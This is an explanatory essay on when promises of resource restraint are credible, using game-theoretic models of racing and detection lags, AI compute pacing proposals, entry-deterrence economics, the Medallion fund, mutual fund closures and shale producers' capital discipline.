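# Deliberate resource restraint by firms and states, and whether AI companies could make it credible

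## What makes a promise to hold back believable

Resource restraint means choosing not to acquire or use available money, capacity or inputs. A family company may turn away investors who would fund its expansion. A government may choose not to build warships it could afford, and an AI company may order fewer chips than its suppliers would sell it. Competitors plan around such choices. A firm can stay small if it expects its rival to do the same, but it will usually expand if it doubts that the rival will hold back.

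The theory of when a promise to hold back is believable comes mostly from economics and the study of international conflict, and much of it is decades old. It was applied to AI after September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), takes this exchange as its starting point.

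### Restraint and its look-alikes

A firm may leave a factory unbuilt for reasons other than restraint. It may be unable to borrow the money, or it may be cautious because it expects the factory to make a loss. It may also want to keep supply short to raise the price, giving up some sales to earn more on the rest. A rival needs to know which reason applies, because each ends under different conditions. The first obstacle disappears when a lender agrees to fund the factory, and caution ends when the forecasts improve. A firm that is keeping the price high will produce more once the lost sales outweigh the gain. Restraint in the strict sense requires that the firm could have paid for the capacity, had a use for it and still declined to build it.

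Outsiders can see that a site is empty, but not why. Schelling remarked in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether a visible tactic is calculated, intuitive or inadvertent. The actor's own explanation does little to settle the question, because a company that is short of money gains by claiming to hold back on principle, and one that does hold back on principle may call it prudence to reassure its shareholders.

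Restraint also needs a baseline, since it means taking less than one could have. Schelling gives the example of the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe, which announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would get larger allotments and the others smaller ones. Because the agency had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the scheme lacked plausibility. A company that promises to buy fewer chips than it "could" is in much the same position. A numerical ceiling at least gives outsiders a figure to compare with what they find.

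### Why proposals for AI fix on computing power

A promise may have to be about something the other side can observe, even if the other side cares about something else. In one of Schelling's examples, an employer pays a salesman by commission because it can count sales but cannot measure effort. In AI, the worry is how capable the models become, and the best observable proxy is compute, the processing power used to train and run them. Engineers often measure compute in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the work one chip does in an hour. Companies use compute for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. They also use it for later training, experiments, and answering customers.

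*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates the inputs to AI on four criteria: how easily outsiders can detect an input, how easily its holder can keep others from using it, how well it can be measured, and how few suppliers it has. The paper rates compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and skilled people high on none.

Computing power is easier to monitor and control than data, algorithms or talent, largely for physical reasons. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, already took tens of thousands of chips in 2024. A cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. TSMC in Taiwan made most of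 the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once published, and there is no agreed way to measure talent.

A limit on compute only partly restricts what an AI company can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a company could stay within the limit and still advance by hiring more researchers. This is substitution, which means obeying a limit on one resource while expanding another that has no limit. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

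### Binding oneself

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or can no longer break it. Schelling described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to ...".

His main illustration is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Simply saying that he will go no higher achieves little. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total. Since that is more than the house is worth to him, he would now really refuse to pay it, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or give up the sale.

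The buyer's bet with a third party has two weaknesses, and both matter for corporate pledges. The bet has no effect unless the seller knows about it. The seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which returns the negotiation to where it began. A limit that a company's own board can lift has this second weakness in an extreme form, because a company that wants to be released can release itself.

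Unlike the buyer's bet, a promise to hold back is a commitment to the other side, which must have some way to punish a breach. Schelling points to the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Being open to lawsuits helps the corporation, because otherwise nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it. Where no court will enforce a promise, he suggests dividing it into parts. Two parties who each agree to give a million dollars if the other does will both hesitate to go first. If they alternate small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and each payment is evidence about whether the next will be made.

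Even well-intentioned actors need commitment devices. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analysed time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and says it will not put up dams there. People know that once houses are there, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they build, and the government puts up the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone use it freely, but if inventors expect that, they will invent less.

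The problem arises even though the government in these examples weighs the whole future correctly at every date. When it later decides what to do, it takes other people's earlier choices as given, although those choices depended on what people expected it to decide. A company that sincerely pledges restraint can face the same problem. If its rival believes the pledge and slows down, racing ahead becomes more profitable for the company than it was on the day of the pledge.

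*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back their words with costs. They tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through, as when a public declaration would make voters punish a retreat. They sink costs when they bear the expense at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) notes that scholars of international relations had often confused the two.

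A leader can back a promise by spending money up front or by tying his hands. The money is gone whether or not he keeps his word, so it does not alter his later choice. Spending it is a costly signal, an act that an insincere leader would find too expensive to imitate, and it reveals what he already wanted. Tying his hands changes what he will want to do when he is tempted to break the promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon conceded that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to hold in every real case.

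Real acts usually combine these methods. A company that scraps a half-built data centre signals restraint by losing money, and also slows any later expansion. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies costs by when the actor incurs them and whether they depend on its conduct, which adds two types to sunk and tied-hands costs. Instalment costs fall due in the future regardless of what happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. An actor incurs reducible costs now and can recover them by keeping its word, as a tenant recovers a deposit. In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This suggests that a company might make its promise more believable without ruining itself, though the experiments concerned international politics.

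### A race between two firms

A simple model shows how much a promise to hold back depends on detecting cheating. Two firms decide every quarter whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3. If one races alone, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. If both race, each earns 1. A single quarter is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 1 rather than 0 if it races), so both race and earn 1 each.

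Repetition can rescue restraint. Let each firm hold back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then race for ever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Write T for the payoff from racing alone, R for the payoff from joint restraint and P for the payoff from joint racing. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next quarter relative to the present one, and let k be the number of quarters for which cheating goes unseen. A firm that always holds back has a stream worth R/(1 − δ). A cheater collects T for k quarters and P ever after, which is worth

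[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The textbook condition is the case k = 1. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner, used payoffs of T = 37, R = 30 and P = 17. With those payoffs, the threshold for the probability of another round is 7/20, or 0.35, well below the 0.8 used in the experiment.

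For the two firms, the right-hand side is 1/3. At δ = 0.9 per quarter, cheating can go undetected for about 10 quarters before it becomes worthwhile. If the payoff from racing alone is 10 instead of 4, the right-hand side rises to 7/9 and the tolerable lag falls to about 2 quarters. The table gives the longest detection lag, in whole quarters, at which restraint still holds.

| Payoff from racing alone | (T − R)/(T − P) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
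|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, when the payoff from racing alone is 4, restraint holds whether inspectors catch cheating within two quarters or eight. When the payoff is 10, restraint holds only with the faster inspector. Above 21, it fails even if cheating is discovered after a single quarter. Fast detection therefore matters most when a short lead is most valuable, which is also when a firm has the strongest reason to hide what it is doing. Patience helps, but a δ of 0.9 a quarter already means discounting by about a third a year, and a firm that fears bankruptcy may discount more steeply.

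The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it puts the two firms back on equal terms, at 1 each, as soon as the cheating comes to light. In a technological race, the cheater keeps its head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes this lasting advantage in its model. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g within that range. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that both advance at exactly g. If new models stay hidden inside a company for a time L before release, a firm can develop at speed 1 unseen for that long and gain a lasting lead of L(1 − g).

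Fudenberg and Koh find that whether pacing can hold depends on the size of the risk. When the risk is low, pacing fails however short the detection lag, because racing is worth more. When it is high, pacing can hold at any lag, since a firm would not want to race even against a rival that never reacted. In between, pacing can hold only up to a certain lag, so this is the only range where quicker detection is decisive. They conclude that companies in this range would gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access.

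### When each side would rather stop

Some executives describe preferences that differ from those in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm would like to race while its rival holds back. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange because it fits a different game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other does.

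Suppose the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the risk of disaster offsets the gain from winning, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), and racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (1 against 0), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Mutual restraint no longer needs a penalty to sustain it, but each side must believe there is at least a one-half probability that the other will hold back. If holding back alone yields −5 instead of 0, that probability rises to six in seven.

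Talk is more informative in such a game. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that costless messages can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. But a firm that has already decided to race also has a reason to promise restraint, because it earns 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival doesn't.

Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* models stopping as irreversible, so a firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even though both firms would rather stop together. Faster detection can also backfire when the firms trust each other only moderately. Each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which can eliminate an equilibrium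 in which both stop early. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium.

The main dispute is over which game a given race resembles, which depends on the prize for winning and how bad a disaster would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is so dangerous that mutual restraint is the sound choice for each. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. When the loss looks small compared with the winner's advantage, both states race. When it looks larger, they enter the game of assurance, and when it is larger still, each pauses whatever the other does. For some values, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

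A third set of numbers shows how much the value of joint restraint depends on the assumed risk of disaster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely each earn 59 in total. Two who never do each earn 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint restraint is therefore the better outcome only if the risk exceeds about 13%, and below that the players have nothing to gain from a promise to hold back.

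Two companies may disagree about how likely disaster is. The one that thinks it unlikely is in a prisoner's dilemma, tempted to break an agreement even if its rival keeps it, while the more worried company would hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. Neither can observe the other's estimate of the risk. An agreement that relies only on assuring each company that the other will hold back is safe only if both are worried enough, which is a reason to design the limit as if at least one would cheat.

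### Questions to ask of any case

The theory suggests what to look for when a firm or a state says that it is holding back, or appears to be.

- What did the actor give up, measured against what it could really have had? Without an answer nobody can tell restraint from inability.
- Why did it hold back? A motive that depends on prices or forecasts will change when they do.
- Who could see it, and how soon would they have noticed a breach? The tolerable delay shrinks as the value of a lead grows.
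- What would reversal have cost, in money, in reputation and in breakout time, the time the actor would need to regain what it gave up? A pledge that its maker can undo in an afternoon is close to cheap talk, however expensive it was to announce.
- What did rivals do? They may have followed or ignored the restraint, or used it to get ahead. If the actor made a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if named rivals did the same, their conduct also decides whether it was still bound.
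- How did it end? Restraint that no rival ever tested says little about what would have happened under pressure, so the cases that reveal most are those in which breaking the promise had become profitable.

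## Firms that profit from staying small

Growth can lower a firm's profit by provoking a larger rival that would otherwise have left it alone. It can also reduce the firm's returns directly, as when an investor buys so much of a stock that it pushes up the price. The firm needs to convince someone else that it will not grow later only in the first case, where it has to convince the rival.

### An entrant that cannot grow

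*Judo Economics* (Gelman and Salop, 1983) models a small firm entering a market dominated by a single large firm. The title refers to the entrant using its rival's size against it. Matching the entrant's lower price would cost the large firm money on every unit it sells, so it may prefer to lose a few customers.

The entrant moves first and sets a price and a maximum output that it cannot change later. The incumbent then sets a single price for all its customers. Customers buy from the incumbent if the prices are equal, but prefer the entrant if it charges any less.

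Suppose customers buy Q = 100 − P units at price P, and neither firm has any costs. Alone, the incumbent would charge 50 and earn 2,500. An entrant then offers 20 units at a price of 20. If the incumbent matches that price, it sells 80 units and earns 1,600, and the entrant sells nothing. If the incumbent tolerates the entrant, and the entrant's 20 units go to the customers willing to pay most, the remaining demand is 80 − P. The incumbent then does best by charging 40 and selling 40 units, which also earns 1,600. Gelman and Salop assume that an indifferent incumbent tolerates the entrant, which therefore earns 400. An entrant with unlimited capacity would earn nothing, because the incumbent would lose every customer if it tolerated the entrant, so it would always match the entrant's price.

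With a capacity of k units and a price of p, the incumbent tolerates the entrant as long as

[(100 − k)/2]² ≥ p(100 − p).

The left side is what the incumbent earns from the remaining customers, and the right side is what it earns by matching the entrant's price. The table shows the highest price that an entrant of each size can charge without provoking the incumbent to cut its price.

| Entrant's capacity | Highest tolerated price | Entrant's profit | Incumbent's profit |
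|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.2 | 282 | 2,025 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 14.3 | 429 | 1,225 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 400 | 900 |
| 60 | 4.2 | 250 | 400 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 81 | 100 |

The entrant does best with about 29 units, although it could make more at no cost and would find buyers for them. The exact figure depends on who gets the cheap units. If they go to random buyers rather than to those willing to pay the most, the incumbent loses fewer of its best customers and will tolerate 28 units at a price of 20. It also keeps charging 50, as if the entrant were not there, until the entrant exceeds that limit and loses all its sales at once.

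This depends on the entrant being unable to expand. Suppose it promises to sell only 20 units at a price of 20 but can quietly add capacity. Once the incumbent has settled on a price of 40, the entrant could serve the whole demand of 80 units at its own price and earn 1,600 instead of 400, leaving the incumbent with nothing. An incumbent that foresees this matches the entrant's price from the start, so the entrant earns nothing. Even a small doubt is enough to make the incumbent match. If it expects the entrant to sell 21 units instead of 20, it would earn 1,560 by tolerating the entrant, less than the 1,600 from matching.

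An entrant that accepts less profit can give the incumbent reason to leave it alone even if the incumbent doubts its promise to stay small. By selling 10 units at a price of 20, the entrant earns only 200, but the incumbent now makes 2,025 by leaving it alone. The incumbent would do so even if it saw a one-in-five chance that the entrant would break its word and take the whole market.

In the 1982 working paper behind the article, Gelman and Salop acknowledge the difficulty, since a firm might secretly add capacity or buy extra output from subcontractors. They suggest that a product with limited appeal may be a more believable limit than a small factory, because widening its appeal could require new tooling or a new advertising campaign. The strategy also fails if the incumbent can identify the customers the entrant is targeting and offer the discount only to them.

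The two economists took some real cases from the airline industry. In 1978 the American carrier TWA proposed a cheaper fare between Chicago and Los Angeles, together with a large cut in its seats on the route. Regulators still had to approve fare cuts, so TWA argued in detail that its rivals would not suffer, because demand for their flights would rise with fewer TWA seats on sale. Continental, a rival on the route, did not accept this and said it would have to match the fare.

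A few years later, in the winter of 1981–82, Continental was the one offering the discount. It lowered the fare on its one-stop flights across the United States, a market in which it had only a small share. Its rivals matched the fare even on their nonstop flights. A Continental spokesman protested that its capacity was limited and its discount deep, so retaliation was against the rivals' own interest. This is almost exactly the argument of Gelman and Salop's model, and they count the episode among several that violate it. Airlines can easily observe one another's capacity, so secrecy about Continental's capacity is unlikely to explain the rivals' response. They may have doubted that its capacity would stay small, since an airline can move aircraft from one route to another.

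### Why building commits a firm and not building does not

Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (working paper 1979, journal article 1980) describes the opposite strategy, in which an established firm builds capacity before a possible entrant decides whether to come in. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, the firm can add to this capacity later but cannot reduce it. The cost of the plant is therefore sunk by the time the entrant arrives, and the incumbent counts only the cost of running it.

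Demand is still 100 − P, but each unit of capacity now costs 40 and running it costs nothing. The firms choose quantities, and the price adjusts until everything sells. If neither firm builds in advance, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400, so an entrant that must spend 100 to set up comes in. If the incumbent has already built 40 units, it will use them all. The entrant's best option is then to sell 10 units at a price of 50, which earns 100 and just covers its entry cost, so it has no reason to enter. The incumbent, alone in the market, earns 800.

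Capacity deters entry only to the extent that the incumbent would use it if a rival entered. In this example, capacity beyond about 47 units adds nothing to the threat because the incumbent would leave it idle. In an earlier model by the economist Michael Spence, firms held spare capacity to deter rivals. Dixit objected that they would not carry out the threat once a rival had entered.

In a 2022 lecture at MIT, the economist Glenn Ellison described such investments as choices that cost money and are hard to undo. A firm that has built a factory will not "unbuild" it, which makes Dixit's large incumbent believable. Gelman and Salop's small entrant is hard to believe because a firm that leaves a site empty can build there next year. Their model avoids this problem by assuming that the entrant's limit is irrevocable.

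Ellison also gives an example of a firm that invests less to keep rivals away. When a burrito shop advertises burritos in general, it enlarges the local market, which may attract a second burrito shop. It therefore advertises less than it would if no competitor could open nearby. The shop doesn't need to promise anything, because the competitor is deterred by the size of the market at the time it decides whether to open.

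### Why a fund sends money back

Medallion, a fund run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, trades stocks, bonds and commodities by algorithm. The firm's founder, Jim Simons, believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large. According to Fortune (2024), he stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993 and removed all outside investors in 2005. The magazine Institutional Investor reported that from 2006 only employees, former employees and their families would remain invested. The firm's finance chief, Mark Silber, said the purpose was to limit the fund's size and so keep its returns high.

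Closing the fund to new money would not have kept it small, because its own profits would have made it grow. At the time it held $5.4 billion and had reportedly returned 34.2% a year since 1988. It would have passed $100 billion within ten years if it had kept its profits and continued to earn that rate. Renaissance instead paid out the profits every year, which held the fund to around $10 billion, according to Fortune.

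Size hurts a trading fund because its own orders move prices. A fund that has spotted an underpriced share can buy a few thousand at close to the going price. If it wants a few million, its buying drives the price up towards what the share is worth, and it must put the rest of its money into weaker investments. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models the whole industry using this effect. In the model, investors send money to managers who have done well, and the funds grow until investors can expect no more from them, after fees, than from holding the market. Even skilled managers' returns therefore fade as their funds grow.

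A manager who charges a percentage of assets has more reason to let a fund grow than people who manage their own money. Suppose, for illustration, that a fund of q billion dollars beats the market by 10 − q percentage points before fees. Its total gain over the market is then $90 million at a size of $1 billion, $250 million at $5 billion and $90 million again at $9 billion. People who manage their own money want the largest total gain, so they stop at $5 billion. A manager who charges 1% of assets collects $50 million at $5 billion but $90 million at $9 billion, so this manager keeps accepting new money. Investors continue to arrive until the fund reaches $9 billion, where the fee equals the remaining advantage.

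Medallion's employees have been in that position since the outsiders left. The fund still charged them high fees (5% of assets and 44% of profits, according to Fortune). Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) describes this as puzzling, because the employees were in effect paying the fees to their own firm. Whatever the reason for the fees, nobody inside had much to gain from managing a bigger fund with lower returns.

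Renaissance still accepted outsiders' money, however. In a form of substitution, it launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, which was open to outside investors, in July 2005, around the time it was removing them from Medallion. Medallion gained 76% in 2020, while Institutional Investor reported that the equities fund had lost 22.62% by 25 December.

Researchers dispute how far Medallion's reasoning applies to ordinary funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance*, used the research firm Morningstar's star ratings to test whether size hurts returns. Two funds with almost the same returns can fall on either side of a rating threshold, and the better-rated one then attracts more money for reasons that have little to do with skill. If size hurts, that fund should then do worse, but the working-paper version found little evidence that it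 does. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model contains an error in how it treats funds that are away from their best size. Neither paper rules out a size limit for Medallion, whose managers knew their own trading costs, but an ordinary share fund that cites its size as a reason to close needs better evidence than the general theory.

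### Mutual funds that close to new investors

Medallion is a hedge fund, a lightly regulated type of fund that usually takes a share of profits as well as a percentage of assets. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of another hedge fund. Mutual funds, which pool money from the public, have less obvious reasons to turn money away because they typically charge only a fixed percentage of assets. A mutual fund that closes to new money seems to give up income for the sake of its existing investors, and managers usually say they are protecting performance.

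Bris, Gulen and colleagues (2007), in *Good Stewards, Cheap Talkers, or Family Men*, studied 125 share funds that closed to new investors between 1993 and 2004, after a period of high returns and unusually large inflows. The managers raised fees when they closed the funds, to make up for the income they lost by limiting the funds' size. On a $3 billion fund, raising the fee from 1% to 1.1% brings in as much as managing another $300 million at the old rate. When the funds shrank, the managers reopened them, and returns after reopening were no better than ordinary. Investors had paid higher fees even though the closures were not evidence of the managers' skill.

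Covachev (2023), in *The paradox of closing mutual funds to new investors*, found much the same in a larger sample of 9,575 American share funds from 2003 to 2017, of which 702 closed at least once. The closed funds fell back towards average performance as much as comparable funds that had stayed open. Covachev also compared each closed fund with a "ghost" portfolio of the shares it had held before closing, in the same proportions. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that the shares behind the earlier success had stopped doing so well, something that closing a fund cannot prevent.

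Covachev also estimated how much money the closed funds had turned away. Comparable funds that stayed open had net inflows averaging only 0.06% a month, so most of the closed funds would not have received much new money if they had stayed open. A manager who closes a fund just before demand falls gives up very little, even though the announcement looks like a sacrifice.

Closing a fund may also help a company earn more from its other funds. According to Covachev, Zhao studied 139 closed funds and found that closing a star fund drew money into the same company's other funds. Chen and colleagues found that some companies closed a fund and opened a near copy with higher fees. They also found, contrary to most of the evidence, that funds closed without being copied kept up their performance. Some managers may therefore have meant what they said, but investors could not easily tell which ones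 from the announcements.

### Restraint without a promise

Medallion was still closed to the public in 2020, 27 years after Simons stopped taking new money from clients. It stayed closed because the people who could have reopened it would have been worse off if they had. Competition did not weaken that motive, because a rival fund's growth does not make an extra billion dollars in Medallion more profitable, and may make it less profitable if the rival is chasing the same trades. Renaissance could therefore limit the fund's size without a contract or an inspector, and without needing anyone to believe it would.

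Mutual fund managers usually earn more from a larger fund, but they found other income while their funds were closed and let investors back in when there was room. Gelman and Salop's entrant has a stronger incentive to grow, because it could raise its profit from 400 to 1,600 by expanding once its rival has decided to tolerate it. Only this entrant needs a credible commitment, and the model assumes that it has one.

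Medallion barely qualifies as restraint in the strict sense, since Renaissance could have raised more money but saw no profitable way to invest it in that fund. The fund's long record is good evidence that Simons and his colleagues believed their algorithms had limits. If they had found a strategy that worked as well with $100 billion as with $10 billion, they would have lost their reason for sending money back, and the fund's history doesn't show whether they would have kept doing so.

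## Oil producers that held back drilling and output

American shale companies and the members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, have left oil in the ground that they could have sold at a profit. The shale companies held back because their shareholders wanted cash more than growth. OPEC's members promised one another to stay within quotas, though most of them gain if they exceed their own quota while the others comply.

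### Why shale companies stopped chasing growth

Shale companies drill sideways through oil-bearing rock and crack it open with water and sand. A new well's output typically falls by more than half in its first year, so a company has to keep drilling just to maintain its output. During the 2010s, the listed companies borrowed heavily and sold new shares to drill far more wells than that required. American output soared, but oil prices collapsed in 2014 and again during the 2020 pandemic, and shareholders lost a lot of money.

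Shareholders then asked for what the industry calls capital discipline, which means keeping drilling budgets modest and paying out cash instead of reinvesting it. Companies had often given executives bonuses for raising output. Many boards dropped or shrank those bonuses and began to reward return on capital and free cash flow, the money left over after drilling. Pioneer Natural Resources and Devon Energy adopted dividends that rise and fall with free cash flow, and other companies bought back shares.

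A board can reverse any of these policies, so they bind a company less tightly than an enforceable contract would. But money already paid to shareholders can no longer pay for rigs. If a company cuts its payout to drill more, shareholders will see the cut and can sell their shares the same day. If that lowers the share price, executives lose money too, because they usually own shares.

Analysts often measure discipline by the reinvestment rate, the share of operating cash flow that a company spends on wells and other capital projects. Many shale companies had rates above 100% in the 2010s, but by 2022 the large listed ones were reinvesting roughly half of their cash flow or less. The rate also falls when higher oil prices raise cash flow, so a drop is evidence of restraint only if more wells would have been profitable. For example, a company might produce 100,000 barrels a day, pay $40 a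 barrel in running costs, taxes and interest, and need to spend $875 million a year on new wells to maintain its output. With oil at $60 a barrel, its annual cash flow would be $730 million and its reinvestment rate 120%. At $100, its cash flow would be $2.19 billion, and the same spending would give a rate of 40%.

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, drilling more wells would clearly have been profitable. American crude averaged $103 a barrel while the Dallas Fed (2022), the branch of the US central bank that covers Texas, ran its quarterly survey of oil executives. Large producers needed only $49 a barrel on average to profit from a new well. Yet the median large producer planned to raise output by just 6% that year, and a quarter of large producers planned no growth.

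The survey also asked executives for the primary reason listed producers were holding back, and 59% chose investor pressure to maintain capital discipline. Another 11% chose environmental, social and governance issues, and 15% gave other reasons, mainly shortages of workers and equipment. Only 6% blamed government regulation, according to IEEFA's *Shale Producers Find They Have Little Wiggle Room in 2022*.

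The question also went to private drillers and to the contractors that supply rigs and crews, so many of these executives were describing companies other than their own. Some commented that they could not single out one cause. One thought listed companies would not grow until the gap narrowed between the current oil price and the much lower price for later delivery. Respondents on average expected a price of $93 by the end of the year, which was below the price at the time but nearly twice what a large producer needed. Caution about prices can therefore explain only part of the restraint.

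The executives disagreed about what would end the restraint. Of them, 41% thought a price between $80 and $99 a barrel would be enough to return publicly traded producers to growth, even though oil already cost more than that. They may have meant a sustained price. Another 29% thought the return to growth did not depend on the price of oil.

### Drillers without public shareholders

Privately owned drillers did not have to please stock market investors, and in 2021 and 2022 they added rigs much faster than listed companies. The Dallas Fed's results separate producers by size, not ownership, but small producers are mostly private, and their plans differed sharply from those of large producers.

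| | March 2022 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of American crude during the survey | $103 | $95 |
| Price large producers needed for a new well | $49 | $59 |
| Price small producers needed for a new well | $59 | $68 |
| Plans of large producers | Median growth of 6% | Almost 70% left the number of wells unchanged |
| Plans of small producers | Median growth of 15% | Almost 60% planned more wells |

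Only 20 large producers answered the question about growth in 2022, so the 6% is a rough figure. Large producers also pump more than 80% of American crude, which limits how much small producers could offset the large ones' restraint. Some small producers were not free to expand either. One executive reported that private-equity funding for oil and gas had fallen by 70 to 80% over several years, which left independents unable to rely on outside money. In 2024 two listed companies also bought two of the biggest private drillers, exposing more wells to shareholder pressure. Occidental bought CrownRock, and Diamondback bought Endeavor.

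A second test came in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, removed about 15% of the world's oil supply. American crude rose from an average of $61 a barrel before the crisis to a peak of $115. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, found that American output barely responded in the first month or the first quarter. They attribute this to the cost of adjusting production and the time needed to finish a well and start pumping. Even a company that wanted to grow could not have done so that quickly, so flat output in the spring of 2026 is not evidence of restraint.

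Drilling plans are more informative because a company can change them at once. Three weeks into the war, the Dallas Fed (2026) found that most large producers had not changed theirs, although oil cost about $36 a barrel more than they needed. By June, almost half of all the firms in its survey had raised their capital spending, but 80% of producers had not changed how much they expected to spend the following year. Executives expected oil to cost about $78 a barrel in two years. When asked how much American output would grow in 2027 if oil stayed at $100, $125 or $150, they most often answered between 250,000 and 500,000 barrels a day for all three prices.

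In August, listed producers were still putting dividends and buybacks ahead of drilling (Reuters, *Shale profits surge as war on Iran lifts crude to $126*, 2026). In October, the head of a large company in the Permian Basin, the main American shale region, said that drilling as much as possible was a way to "commit economic suicide" (McDonnell, *Trump and an oil shock aren't enough for Texan drillers*, 2026).

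Capital discipline slowed the growth of American oil output but did not stop it, and output reached record levels. In April the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had forecast 13.51 million barrels a day for 2026, slightly less than the year before, as McCartney (2026) reported. By October, the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put the figures at 13.7 million for 2025, 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. On these figures, output grew about 1.5% in 2026, when the international oil price averaged some 40% more than in 2025.

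### An accusation of collusion

Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, was among the most outspoken advocates of discipline. In February 2022 he said on television that Pioneer would not change its growth plans whether oil cost $100, $150 or $200. Such statements reassure shareholders, but rivals hear them too and can expect a higher price for their own oil if a large competitor does not expand.

In May 2024, while reviewing Exxon Mobil's purchase of Pioneer, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Sheffield had sought to coordinate output with other oil producers. So that the purchase could go ahead, Exxon agreed to keep Sheffield off its board and out of any advisory role. It also agreed not to appoint most other Pioneer employees and directors to the board for five years. The FTC finalized the order containing these terms in January 2025.

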